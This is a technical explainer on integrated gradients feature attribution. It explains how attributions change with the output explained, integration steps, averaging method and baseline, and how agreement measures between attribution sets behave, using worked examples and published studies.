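# How stable integrated gradients attributions are across data splits, subtasks and baselines

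## What does integrated gradients compute, and how are two sets of attributions compared?

Integrated gradients (IG) explains an individual output of a neural network by dividing it among the input features. Each feature receives a score, called its attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to networks for image recognition, eye disease grading, question classification, translation and chemistry.

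IG scores depend on the network, the example, the reference input from which IG starts (the baseline), and how an analyst averages scores over a dataset. The top-ranked feature may therefore differ between validation and test data even if the network is unchanged. Whether this difference matters depends on what IG computes and what the usual agreement scores measure.

Suppose a classifier detects hallucinations, meaning statements in a language model's answer that the source text does not support. It uses five features: the language model's uncertainty about its word choices, the share of words that the answer and source have in common, the answer's length, its count of names, and its count of numbers. The classifier computes a raw score, the logit, from these features, and a sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. The classifier's operators want to know which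 features contributed most to a verdict. If most of the score came from length, the classifier would probably fail on short answers, even if it was accurate on the data at hand.

### The formula and its properties

A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature moves slightly. Scoring features by their gradients fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. This function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient, and so the score, is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

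IG uses the gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the output being explained, and i indexes the features. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at that point, and the integral averages this slope along the line. The factor in front is the change in feature i from baseline to input. The attribution is therefore the average slope times this change, in the units of the output. In the one-feature case with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full change in the output.

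IG attributions satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sarpong and Commey (2026) prove this in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If g(α) is the output at the point α on the line, then by the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum, over all features, of the slope in each feature times the distance that feature travels. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

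Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. This follows from completeness, since no other feature can account for the change. Second, a feature that the function does not depend on must receive zero attribution.

The last property, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input receive the same attributions, whatever their internal weights. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists two other popular methods that satisfy it: SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Two networks that give identical outputs on a whole test set may still receive different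 IG attributions, because their outputs can differ at points between the baseline and the test examples, where IG takes its gradients.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3). IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley-Shubik method from economics gives each feature one half. They call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The same function shows that a small change in the input can change the attributions abruptly. IG attributes the whole output to x₁ at (1, 1.1) and to x₂ at (1.1, 1), although the output is the same at both inputs.

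### The linear case

A linear classifier makes the formula easy to check. Let the logit be a constant plus the sum of wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of feature i. The slope in feature i is wᵢ everywhere on the line, so its average is wᵢ and the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

If uncertainty has a weight of 2, a value of 0.8 and a baseline value of 0.3, its attribution is 1.0. Word overlap, with a weight of −1.5, a value of 0.2 and a baseline value of 0.6, has an attribution of +0.6, because low overlap is evidence of a hallucination. Length, with a weight of 0.5, a value of 0.4 and a baseline value of 0.6, has an attribution of −0.1. If the other two features are at their baseline values, their attributions are zero and the total is 1.5, which is the logit minus its value at the baseline.

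For a linear classifier, a feature's attribution is its weight wᵢ times the difference between its value and its baseline value. A feature with a large weight therefore gets zero attribution on an example where it equals its baseline value, and changing the baseline changes the scores. Averaged over a dataset, the signed attribution is wᵢ times the difference between the feature's mean and its baseline value. Two datasets with different feature means therefore give different average attributions for the same classifier, even when the method is working correctly.

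### Four choices that come before any comparison

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that its results are meaningful only relative to them. For IG, an analyst has to choose the output to explain, the baseline, the number of steps in the numerical integration and the method of averaging. If two sets of attributions differ in any of these choices, a disagreement between them is not evidence about the data or the classifier.

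Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues (2026) state all four in *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions*. Their classifier detects places where fast solar wind runs into slow wind. It takes 11 measurements at each of 864 time steps, covering about six days, and classifies each step. They explain the sum of the logits over the time steps that a catalogue labels as part of the event. Their baseline is the mean of the first 120 time steps of each sequence, roughly 20 hours of quiet wind before the event. They integrate in 128 steps and average absolute attributions over all time steps and all 102 test events. Software defaults can differ from these choices. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* documentation describes the output for a classifier as a class probability, and the explanation library sets every baseline value to zero unless the user supplies others.

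Attributions depend on whether they are computed for the logit or the probability. For a linear classifier followed by a sigmoid, switching from logit to probability shrinks all attributions on one example by the same factor, the change in probability divided by the change in logit, so the order of the features stays the same. If the logit in the example above rises from −0.5 to 1.0, the probability rises from 0.38 to 0.73 and the factor is about 0.24. On another example, where the logit rises from −0.5 to 8, the factor is only about 0.07 because the probability cannot exceed 1. Confident examples therefore have less weight in an average of probability attributions than in an average of logit attributions, which can change the order of the features over a whole dataset. In a deep network, the slopes vary along the line from baseline to input, so the order can also change within a single example.

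Mayank and colleagues use logits because the sigmoid flattens the output and with it the gradients, and *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) does the same. But logits also have a flat stretch. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the line from baseline to input at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, and computed attributions for each part on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. For the image network Inception-v3, the split fell on average at α = 0.28. The second part, where the logit gained only its last 10%, produced attributions about 2.5 times as large overall as the first. Most of them cancelled in the sum, so completeness held. They were also more sensitive to slight noise in the image. Explaining the probability instead can shrink the second part's attributions when the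 probability is close to 1, but Miglani and colleagues warn that it can enlarge them when the output settles at a lower value. These networks are old, and the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current ones. Still, neither the logit nor the probability is the right output to explain in general, and a comparison must use the same one throughout.

### Numerical error

Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a deep network. In practice, software computes the slope at m points on the line and averages, which gives

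IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m

On the flat one-feature function, five steps give an attribution of 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96, against a true value of 1. Completeness reveals this error even when the true attributions are unknown. Subtracting F(x) − F(x′) from the sum of the attributions gives the completeness gap. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of this gap equals the numerical error in the summed integral. Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch, uses 50 integration steps by default and can return the gap under the name "convergence delta".

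The error arises because the slope changes between one point and the next. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error for sums that use the left end of each step. The bound is half the sum, over all steps, of the slope's rate of change times the square of the step length. With m equal steps there are m terms, each proportional to 1/m², so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Consistent with this, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found that the relative gap roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled in a variant of IG for causally linked features. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advised developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off.

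Any study of stability has to check the completeness gap first. If two attributions differ by 3% between validation and test data and the completeness gap is 5%, the difference may be entirely integration error. This error doesn't necessarily average out, because it is largest where the output bends sharply. If test examples lie further from the baseline than validation examples, or if the classifier is more confident on them, the error can differ systematically between the two splits and look like a real shift.

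Accurate attributions require a small gap, but a small gap does not guarantee accuracy, because the errors of different features can cancel. For F = x₁² − x₂², with the baseline at zero and the input (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Ten steps give 1.1 and −1.1, each 10% too large in magnitude. These scores still sum to zero, the correct total, so the gap is zero, as it is for any number of steps.

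Real networks show a milder form of this. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting neural weather forecasts, applied IG to a forecast of Hurricane Laura. With four integration steps, the attributions already accounted for 99.4% of the change in predicted temperature and 98.8% of the change in predicted precipitation. Yet a humidity input and a temperature input swapped places in the ranking between 4 and 64 steps. Their shares were close, so the change was small, but a rank-based comparison would have registered it. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a similar lag for paths inside an image network. The completeness gap was below 1% of the output change from the start, at 8 steps, while the sets of highest-scoring paths were still changing. By 64 steps, these sets shared over 90% of their members with the 512-step result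 on the vast majority of images. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the scores feature by feature, as *GNN-VIEW* does, is a better test than checking the gap alone.

The test should be run on each example, because a small mean gap, such as the value below 0.01 that Mayank and colleagues report, doesn't show how large the worst gap is. In a dataset of 25,450 samples, *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports a median gap of about 0.003 for ordinary IG, with the largest gap about 200,000 times the smallest. One gap very close to zero is enough to inflate that ratio, but the ratio still means that a single figure for the whole dataset describes few of its samples.

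### From one example to a dataset

A local attribution belongs to one example. A global attribution is the average of local attributions over a dataset, commonly taken over either their signed values or their absolute values. The two averages can rank features differently. Suppose word overlap receives +0.5 on five answers and −0.5 on five others, while length receives +0.2 on all ten. Length ranks first by signed average (0.2, against 0 for overlap), but overlap ranks first by absolute average (0.5, against 0.2 for length). Suppose a second set of ten answers has eight overlap attributions of +0.5 and two of −0.5, with length unchanged. The signed average for overlap rises to 0.3, which puts it above length, while its absolute average is still 0.5. Signed averages are therefore sensitive to the mix of cases in a dataset, even when the typical size of the local attributions is constant.

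The solar wind classifier is a real example. By absolute attribution, proton density ranks first with 24.3% of the total, ahead of magnetic field strength with 21.6%. When signs are kept, density has a net negative attribution at several time steps in the middle of the event. Mayank and colleagues explain this by rapid fluctuations in density. Peaks raise the output relative to the quiet-wind baseline, dips lower it, and at some time steps the dips slightly outweigh the peaks. Deep LVPM's *Integrated Gradients*, a software guide for biological data, recommends ranking features by their average absolute attribution and keeping the signed average alongside it to show whether a feature pushes the output mostly one way.

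Averaging absolute attributions can raise the rank of an irrelevant feature whose attributions are noisy. Random errors around zero tend to cancel when their signs are kept, but their absolute values average to a positive number. The result also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after summing over time, and "mean absolute attribution" can describe either procedure. Mayank and colleagues take them at each time step. If they had first summed each event's attributions over time, positive and negative values would have cancelled within the event.

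A global ranking may not hold for a single example. In one weak solar wind event, magnetic field strength ranked above density, the reverse of their global order. Agreement between two global rankings therefore does not guarantee that explanations of single outputs are stable.

### What changes between the two sets

In a fixed-model comparison, the classifier stays the same and only the data or the baseline changes. IG is deterministic once the baseline and the steps are set, so a second run on the same examples gives the same attributions, up to rounding. Any difference beyond integration error must therefore come from the data or the baseline. Because validation and test data contain different examples, local attributions cannot be paired across the two splits, and the comparison has to use global attributions or the distribution of local ones.

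A retraining comparison uses attributions from classifiers trained on different data or with different random seeds. An analyst can explain the same examples with each classifier and compare the local attributions directly, but differences then reflect a change in the function that the network computes. Some designs change both the classifier and the examples, for instance by training and explaining each classifier on its own part of the data. An analyst can separate the two effects by computing attributions for every classifier on every part. Retraining results provide little information about how much one trained classifier's attributions change from validation to test data.

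### Measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement between two explanations of the same output. Of these, 21 counted a different set of top features, 19 a different sign, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features of interest. All but one considered the raw values of different methods incomparable because the methods use different scales. This objection doesn't apply when both sets of attributions come from IG with the same output and the same kind of baseline, because the scores are then in the same units and differences in their size are meaningful.

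Four measures cover most of the published comparisons:

- Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and compares the order of all features. Spearman's version, for n features without ties, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks.
- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that both sets have in common. Krishna and colleagues call it feature agreement and rank by absolute size.
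- Sign agreement is the share of the top k features that appear in both sets with the same sign.
- Difference in magnitude has no standard form. One option is to add up the absolute differences between the two scores of each feature and divide by the total absolute attribution in the first set.

The cases below are invented, and each has five features. The first set of attributions is 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 in every row except the last, where it is 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. Ranks are based on absolute values, and sign agreement covers all five features.

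| Change in the second set | Rank correlation | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap | Sign agreement | Difference in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two features swap scores | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Bottom two features swap scores | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| All scores triple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Top score changes its sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Nearly equal scores reverse their order | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |

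Swapping the top two features leaves the rank correlation at 0.9, although the most important feature has changed. Swapping the bottom two, which hardly anyone would care about, also gives 0.9. The measure is even less sensitive with more features. Among 11 features, swapping the top two leaves the correlation at 0.99. The correlation can also overstate small changes. In the last row it is as low as it can be, although no score has moved by more than 0.04.

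Top-k overlap detects the swap at the top only if k is 1, because it ignores order within the top k. Sign agreement is the only column of the table that isolates a reversed direction, but it treats the reversal of a large score the same as that of a tiny one. Rank correlation depends on whether features are ranked by absolute or signed value. In the case where the top score changes sign, the correlation is 1 with absolute values and 0 with signed values. The difference in magnitude reflects every change, but it does not show which feature changed, and a single dominant feature can account for nearly all of it. Converting scores to percentages, as in the solar wind study, removes overall size from the comparison, so the tripled scores would look identical to the originals.

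The number of near-zero scores also affects which correlation is suitable. The weather model behind *GNN-VIEW* has about 4.8 million input entries, and most of them have almost no influence on a forecast for one place. Two attributions would agree on these entries even if they disagreed on the rest. *GNN-VIEW* therefore compares whole attribution maps with Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, instead of Spearman's, which uses their ranks.

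### Reference levels

Whether an overlap of 0.8 is high depends on the overlap expected by chance. Two sets of k features drawn at random from n features share k/n of their members on average. Krishna and colleagues report top-5 overlap for a dataset with seven features. The expected overlap there is 5/7, or 0.71, and it cannot fall below 0.6, because two groups of five out of seven always share at least three. For the top five of 100 features, the expected overlap is 0.05.

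Random orders have an average rank correlation of zero, but individual correlations vary widely when there are few features. Of the 120 possible orders of five features, 27 have a correlation of at least 0.5 with any given order, and five have a correlation of at least 0.9. For features that both sets rank near the top, the expected sign agreement is 0.5 if signs are random and positive and negative are equally likely. If nine in ten attributions are positive in each set, the expected agreement is 0.82 even when the signs in the two sets are unrelated.

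Shuffled scores are a lenient standard, because two real sets of attributions agree more than chance even when the explanations differ. The formula multiplies every slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so features far from the baseline tend to score high in almost any network. A stricter standard is to compare against attributions from a network with random weights, computed on the same inputs. *GNN-VIEW* did this with five randomised copies of its weather model. For the hurricane forecast, the trained model's attributions resembled those of the random copies less than the random copies' resembled each other, which suggests that training had changed the attributions. However, the ranking of input variables still correlated with the size of the inputs, so part of the agreement between two such rankings can come from the data alone.

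Agreement between splits also has an expected upper limit. Even two random halves of the validation data will not give exactly the same global attributions, since they contain different examples. If those halves have a rank correlation of only 0.85, a correlation of 0.85 between validation and test samples of that size is no sign of a shift.

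## Why does another baseline give another attribution, and how large is the effect?

Changing the baseline is the simplest comparison that keeps the model fixed. The examples also stay the same, so an analyst can directly compare each feature's two attributions on each example.

### A product of two features

Let F = x₁x₂ and let the input be (2, 3), so the output is 6. The slope in each variable is the current value of the other.

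With the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope in x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5 along the line. Since x₁ changes by 2, its attribution is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The slope in x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its attribution is also 3. The attributions sum to 6, which equals the change in output from the baseline to the input (6 − 0), as completeness requires.

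With the baseline (1, 1), the line runs through (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The slope in x₁ averages 2 and x₁ changes by 1, so x₁ gets an attribution of 2. The slope in x₂ averages 1.5 and x₂ changes by 2, so x₂ gets an attribution of 3. The attributions sum to 5, which equals the output at the input (6) minus the output at the baseline (1), so completeness holds again.

With the baseline (0, 3), only x₁ changes along the line. Its slope is 3 throughout and it changes by 2, so its attribution is 6. The slope in x₂ averages 1, but x₂ changes by 0, so its attribution is 0. The attributions sum to 6, which equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, 6 − 0.

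For any baseline (x₁′, x₂′), the average of a feature along a straight line is the midpoint between its two ends, so

IG₁ = (x₁ − x₁′)(x₂ + x₂′)/2 and IG₂ = (x₂ − x₂′)(x₁ + x₁′)/2

These add up to x₁x₂ − x₁′x₂′, so completeness holds for this function. The table shows two more baselines for the input (2, 3).

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
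| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | −1.5 | 7.5 | 6 |

Four of the five baselines have an output of 0, so the attributions for each must add up to 6, but x₁ receives 3, 6, 0 or −1.5 depending on the baseline. The negative score occurs because x₁ falls from 3 to 2 on the way to the input, which lowers the product. Every row correctly divides the change in output from its baseline to the same input, so we cannot use a completeness check to choose between them.

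### What a new baseline changes in every example

Changing the baseline changes the distance between each feature's baseline and input values, and the line along which IG averages the gradients. It also changes the sum of the attributions. If a is the old baseline and b the new one, the sum goes from F(x) − F(a) to F(x) − F(b). The difference, F(a) − F(b), does not depend on x, so for a given network it is the same for every example. If the sums from two baselines differ by any other amount, at least one of the runs contains integration error.

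How the difference divides among the features usually depends on the input. For the product x₁x₂, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lowers the sum of the scores by 1 at every input. At (2, 3), the score of x₁ falls by 1 and that of x₂ stays the same. At (20, 30), the score of x₁ falls by 5.5 and that of x₂ rises by 4.5.

In a linear classifier, each feature's attribution shifts by a constant:

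IGᵢ(x; b) − IGᵢ(x; a) = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) − wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ) = wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

A constant shift can still reorder the features. In the hallucination detector from the previous section, uncertainty had an attribution of 1.0, word overlap 0.6 and length −0.1. Overlap had a weight of −1.5 and a baseline value of 0.6. Suppose the operators decide that a typical faithful answer shares 90% of its words with the source and raise overlap's baseline value to 0.9. The attribution of overlap then rises by −1.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.45 on every answer. On this answer it reaches 1.05 and exceeds the attribution of uncertainty, although the classifier and the answer are unchanged.

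Changing the baseline can also change an attribution's sign. If the operators switch to a baseline of all zeros, and the counts of names and numbers were zero in both the answer and the old baseline, uncertainty now scores 1.6, overlap −0.3 and length 0.2. The sum is still 1.5, because the logit happens to be the same at both baselines. But overlap has switched from evidence for a hallucination to evidence against one, because the answer's overlap of 20% is below the old baseline's 60% but above the new baseline's zero.

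Because the shift is constant, a feature's attributions on two answers x and y differ by wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) under any baseline. The gap between a feature's average signed attribution on validation data and on test data doesn't depend on the baseline either, as long as both splits use the same one. But feature rankings and averages of absolute attributions can change with the baseline. For example, if a feature with a weight of 1 equals 0.4 in half the examples and 0.6 in the other half, its average absolute attribution is 0.1 with a baseline value of 0.5, and 0.5 with a baseline value of 0. A baseline far outside the data can therefore move a feature up the ranking even if the feature barely varies between examples.

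An analyst who recalculates the baseline for each dataset loses this protection as well. If the baseline is the validation mean for the validation data and the test mean for the test data, the average signed attribution of every feature in a linear classifier is wᵢ times zero on both splits, however far the feature's mean has moved between them. The splits would appear to agree perfectly despite the shift. In the solar wind study described earlier, each event had its own baseline, taken from the quiet hours before it. That suits the question of what changed during the event, but the attributions of two events then start from different points.

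### One nonlinear layer

A linear score followed by a single nonlinear function is the next step up. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use a closed form for this case, which they credit to Chalasani and colleagues. For F(x) = H(w·x), where w·x is the sum of wᵢxᵢ and H is a smooth function such as the sigmoid, it reads

IGᵢ(x) = [H(w·x) − H(w·x′)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / (w·(x − x′))

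At any point on the line, the slope in feature i is wᵢ times the slope of H. Since wᵢ is constant, only the slope of H needs averaging. Because w·x changes at a steady rate along the line, the average slope of H is the total rise in H divided by the total change in w·x. Multiplying this average by wᵢ and by the change in the feature, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, gives the formula.

The bracketed term is the total, and the fraction is the feature's share of it. The shares are the same as for the linear score alone, so switching from logit to probability did not change the order of the features on a single example.

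But if we attribute the hallucination detector's probability instead of its logit, the shift from a new baseline is no longer constant, and changing one feature's baseline value also changes the attributions of all the others. With the first baseline, we multiply logit attributions by 0.236 to get probability attributions. Raising the baseline value of overlap from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the logit at the baseline from −0.5 to −0.95 and this factor to 0.232. The attribution of uncertainty therefore falls from 0.236 to 0.232, although its own baseline value hasn't changed. For an answer with a logit of 8, the same change raises the factor from 0.073 to 0.081, so the attribution of uncertainty increases.

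The formula also shows that percentages can be unreliable when the input and the baseline have nearly the same score but different features, because the denominator is then close to zero. Two features with logit attributions of 1.00 and −0.99 have a sum of 0.01, so their shares are 10,000% and −9,900%. A tiny change in the baseline can change such shares drastically. The attributions stay moderate, because the bracket shrinks along with the denominator. An analyst who compares baselines should therefore compare raw attributions, or divide them by the sum of their absolute values.

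Bhusal and colleagues use the closed form to limit how far an attribution can move when the input moves slightly and the baseline stays fixed. Their bound on the change is

(S‖w‖ + ½C‖w‖²‖x − x′‖) × (distance the input moves)

S is the steepest slope of H, C is its greatest curvature, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The bound is stated for changes to the input, but it also applies to changes to the baseline, because following the same line in the opposite direction only reverses the sign of every attribution. In a smooth single-layer model, a slight change of baseline, such as a mean recalculated on a somewhat different sample, therefore has a limited effect, though the bound loosens as the baseline gets further from the input. The bound is much less useful when a blurred photograph replaces a black image, because this is a large change of baseline in a much less regular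 function.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that the output of the deep image network Inception V4 climbed steeply near the baseline and then levelled off, as Miglani and colleagues also measured in Inception-v3. The attribution of a photograph thus depends heavily on how the network behaves on faint images that resemble the baseline more than the photograph. Another baseline starts the line in another region, where the network may respond to different pixels.

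### Why a feature at its baseline value scores zero

In every network, as in the linear case, a feature at its baseline value gets a score of zero because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the IG formula is zero.

With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. Sturmfels and colleagues show this on a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal get no attribution even though they belong to the object the network recognised. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour get zero instead. In their medical example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a recorded level of 0. A baseline of zeros gives this patient's blood sugar an attribution of 0, although that level would be fatal.

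This behaviour is deliberate, because the baseline is supposed to represent the absence of information, and absent features should get no attribution. But the baseline value can itself be informative. For example, a hallucination detector may classify an answer as safe because it contains no numbers, but if the baseline is also zero numbers, the number count gets no attribution.

A feature can therefore score zero even when changing it would change the output. In the product example with the baseline (0, 3), x₂ scores 0, but setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 6 to 0. Similarly, a feature close to its baseline value gets a small score unless the slope is steep. If a feature falls in the ranking under a new baseline, an analyst should check whether the new baseline value is close to the feature's value in the data before interpreting the fall.

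### The usual baselines

The common default baseline is zero. For raw pixel values, this means a black image, and for counts, it means that nothing is there. But if preprocessing subtracts each feature's mean, a baseline of zeros represents an average input.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained networks to detect depression from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Their data came from 140 people, half of them patients, and each example covered two seconds of signal from 19 electrodes. They standardised each electrode's signal with statistics from the training data, so an input of zeros represents a flat trace at the average voltage. They trained five networks in cross-validation and standardised the data anew for each, so the same zeros represent slightly different voltages in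 the five networks.

Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would match the standardised signal's average and spread but contain none of its rhythms. In a linear classifier with normally distributed features, replacing a zero baseline with such noise would multiply every average absolute attribution by √2, an increase of about 41%, without changing the order of the features. This need not hold in a deep network, because the network may respond strongly to the noise itself. Šarčević and Frid report substantial agreement between gradient-based and perturbation-based explanations after averaging absolute attributions over time, people and networks. Because this result compares explanation methods, it does not show how closely IG attributions with a zero baseline agree with those with a noise baseline.

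With a mean baseline, such as the average colour of a dataset, attributions reflect how an example differs from a typical one. For images this baseline is still a single colour, so pixels of that colour get no attribution, just as black pixels get none with a black baseline. A blurred copy of the input keeps the rough layout but removes the detail. Each image then has its own baseline, and the width of the blur must also be chosen. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that blurring favours fine detail. A pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when the image is blurred, so it gets a low score even in the middle of the object.

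They also tried the image furthest from the input within the valid range of pixel values. A bright pixel becomes black and a dark one becomes fully bright, so no pixel can equal its baseline value. However, this baseline resembles a crude negative of the photograph, so it contains a great deal of information about the input and no longer represents absence.

With a random noise baseline, pixels whose baseline values fall close to their input values lose their scores, and these pixels differ from draw to draw. In a linear classifier, the standard deviation of a feature's attribution across draws is the absolute value of its weight times the standard deviation of the noise. IG therefore gives different results on each run unless the analyst fixes the random seed, and some of the variation between two sets of attributions may come from the draw alone. "Gaussian" baselines also differ between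 studies. Sturmfels and colleagues centre the noise on the image they explain, while Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use standard normal noise.

Samples from the training data are the remaining common baseline. Unlike noise, they have realistic values and realistic relations between features. A single sample is an arbitrary choice, so analysts usually average the attributions over many samples.

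### How large is the effect in trained networks?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent numbers for plain IG on photographs in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They explained the predictions of the network ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet photographs, using three baselines: zero, the mean of each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the input. They scored the attributions with DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. The insertion test adds pixels in order of attribution and tracks how fast the network's confidence rises. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and tracks how fast the confidence falls.

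The paper makes the same comparison for two variants of IG that replace the straight line with another path. Guided IG moves the features with the smallest gradients first, and Spectral IG, which the paper proposes, introduces coarse structure before fine detail.

| Method | Zero | Mean | Blurred | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
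| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Changing the baseline from zero to a blurred image nearly doubled plain IG's score, to 0.304, which is a large effect for this field. Plain IG with a zero baseline came eighth in the main comparison of ten methods on the same network and dataset, and a score of 0.304 would have put it third. Each of the three IG variants did best with a different baseline, so the baseline and the path interact, and a result for one variant does not carry over to another.

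DiffID measures the quality of an attribution, not its agreement with another. For a given network and set of images, it depends only on how the attribution orders the pixels. The scores of 0.156 and 0.304 therefore mean that the baselines rank pixels differently on at least some images. They do not show how many pixels changed places, or whether the most important regions stayed the same.

Similar quality scores, however, do not imply similar attributions, as the product example shows. IG attributes the whole output to x₁ with the baseline (0, 3) and to x₂ with the baseline (2, 0). Both attributions give the same results in deletion and insertion tests. Setting the top feature to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0. When features are inserted starting from (0, 0), the output stays at 0 after the first and reaches 6 after the second. The two attributions therefore have identical quality scores,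 although their top-1 overlap is zero.

Quality scores also depend on a baseline, because a test that removes pixels has to put something in their place. In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues tested several baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images with Inception V4. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with either the mean or blurred pixels and measured how fast the logit for the true class fell. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise beat most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blurring, which suggests that a baseline can score better when it resembles the replacement pixels. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of each attribution map, all baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random noise, probably because objects tend to be in the middle of the picture. Sturmfels and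 colleagues did not name a best baseline. They displayed maps from different baselines side by side, but their numerical tests scored each baseline separately and did not measure agreement between the maps.

Myana and colleagues compared twelve baselines, more than any other study discussed here, on two image networks, the transformer EVA-02 and the older convolutional network ResNet101. They tested their own variant, Entropy-Regularized IG, so their results are not direct evidence about plain IG. At each step along the line, plain IG multiplies a feature's slope by the distance that feature moves. The variant instead divides the change in output at that step among all features, giving larger shares to those with larger squared slopes. Because it drops the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel can receive a positive score even with a black baseline.

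For this variant, the constant baselines gave similar results. The insertion and deletion scores for black, white, a random colour, the channel mean and the channel median stayed within 0.7% of their average on EVA-02 and within 4% on ResNet101. Plain IG may well be more sensitive to the choice of colour, because it has the blind spot that the variant lacks. The study by Kim and colleagues suggests this too, with a score of 0.156 for a zero baseline and 0.272 for a mean baseline, although the networks and scores differ.

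With the other baselines, the results depended on the network. Myana and colleagues also measured how well the high-scoring pixels matched the object's true outline, using intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together). On EVA-02, uniform noise raised the insertion score by 4.5% and lowered the match with the outline by 31%. On ResNet101, the same noise lowered the insertion score by 7% but produced the best match of all twelve baselines.

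Standard normal noise had the most striking effect. On EVA-02, the match with the outline fell from 0.132 with a black baseline to 0.032 with noise, while the insertion score rose from 0.591 to 0.612. Judged by the insertion score alone, the baseline would seem to hardly matter. Part of the contrast may come from how the two scores are computed. The insertion score uses only the order of the pixels, whereas the match with the outline uses their attribution values after rescaling to between 0 and 1, so a few extreme pixels can push the rest of the object below the threshold. Even so, the attribution maps must have changed considerably. These are all quality scores, and none measures the rank correlation or top-k overlap between maps from two baselines.

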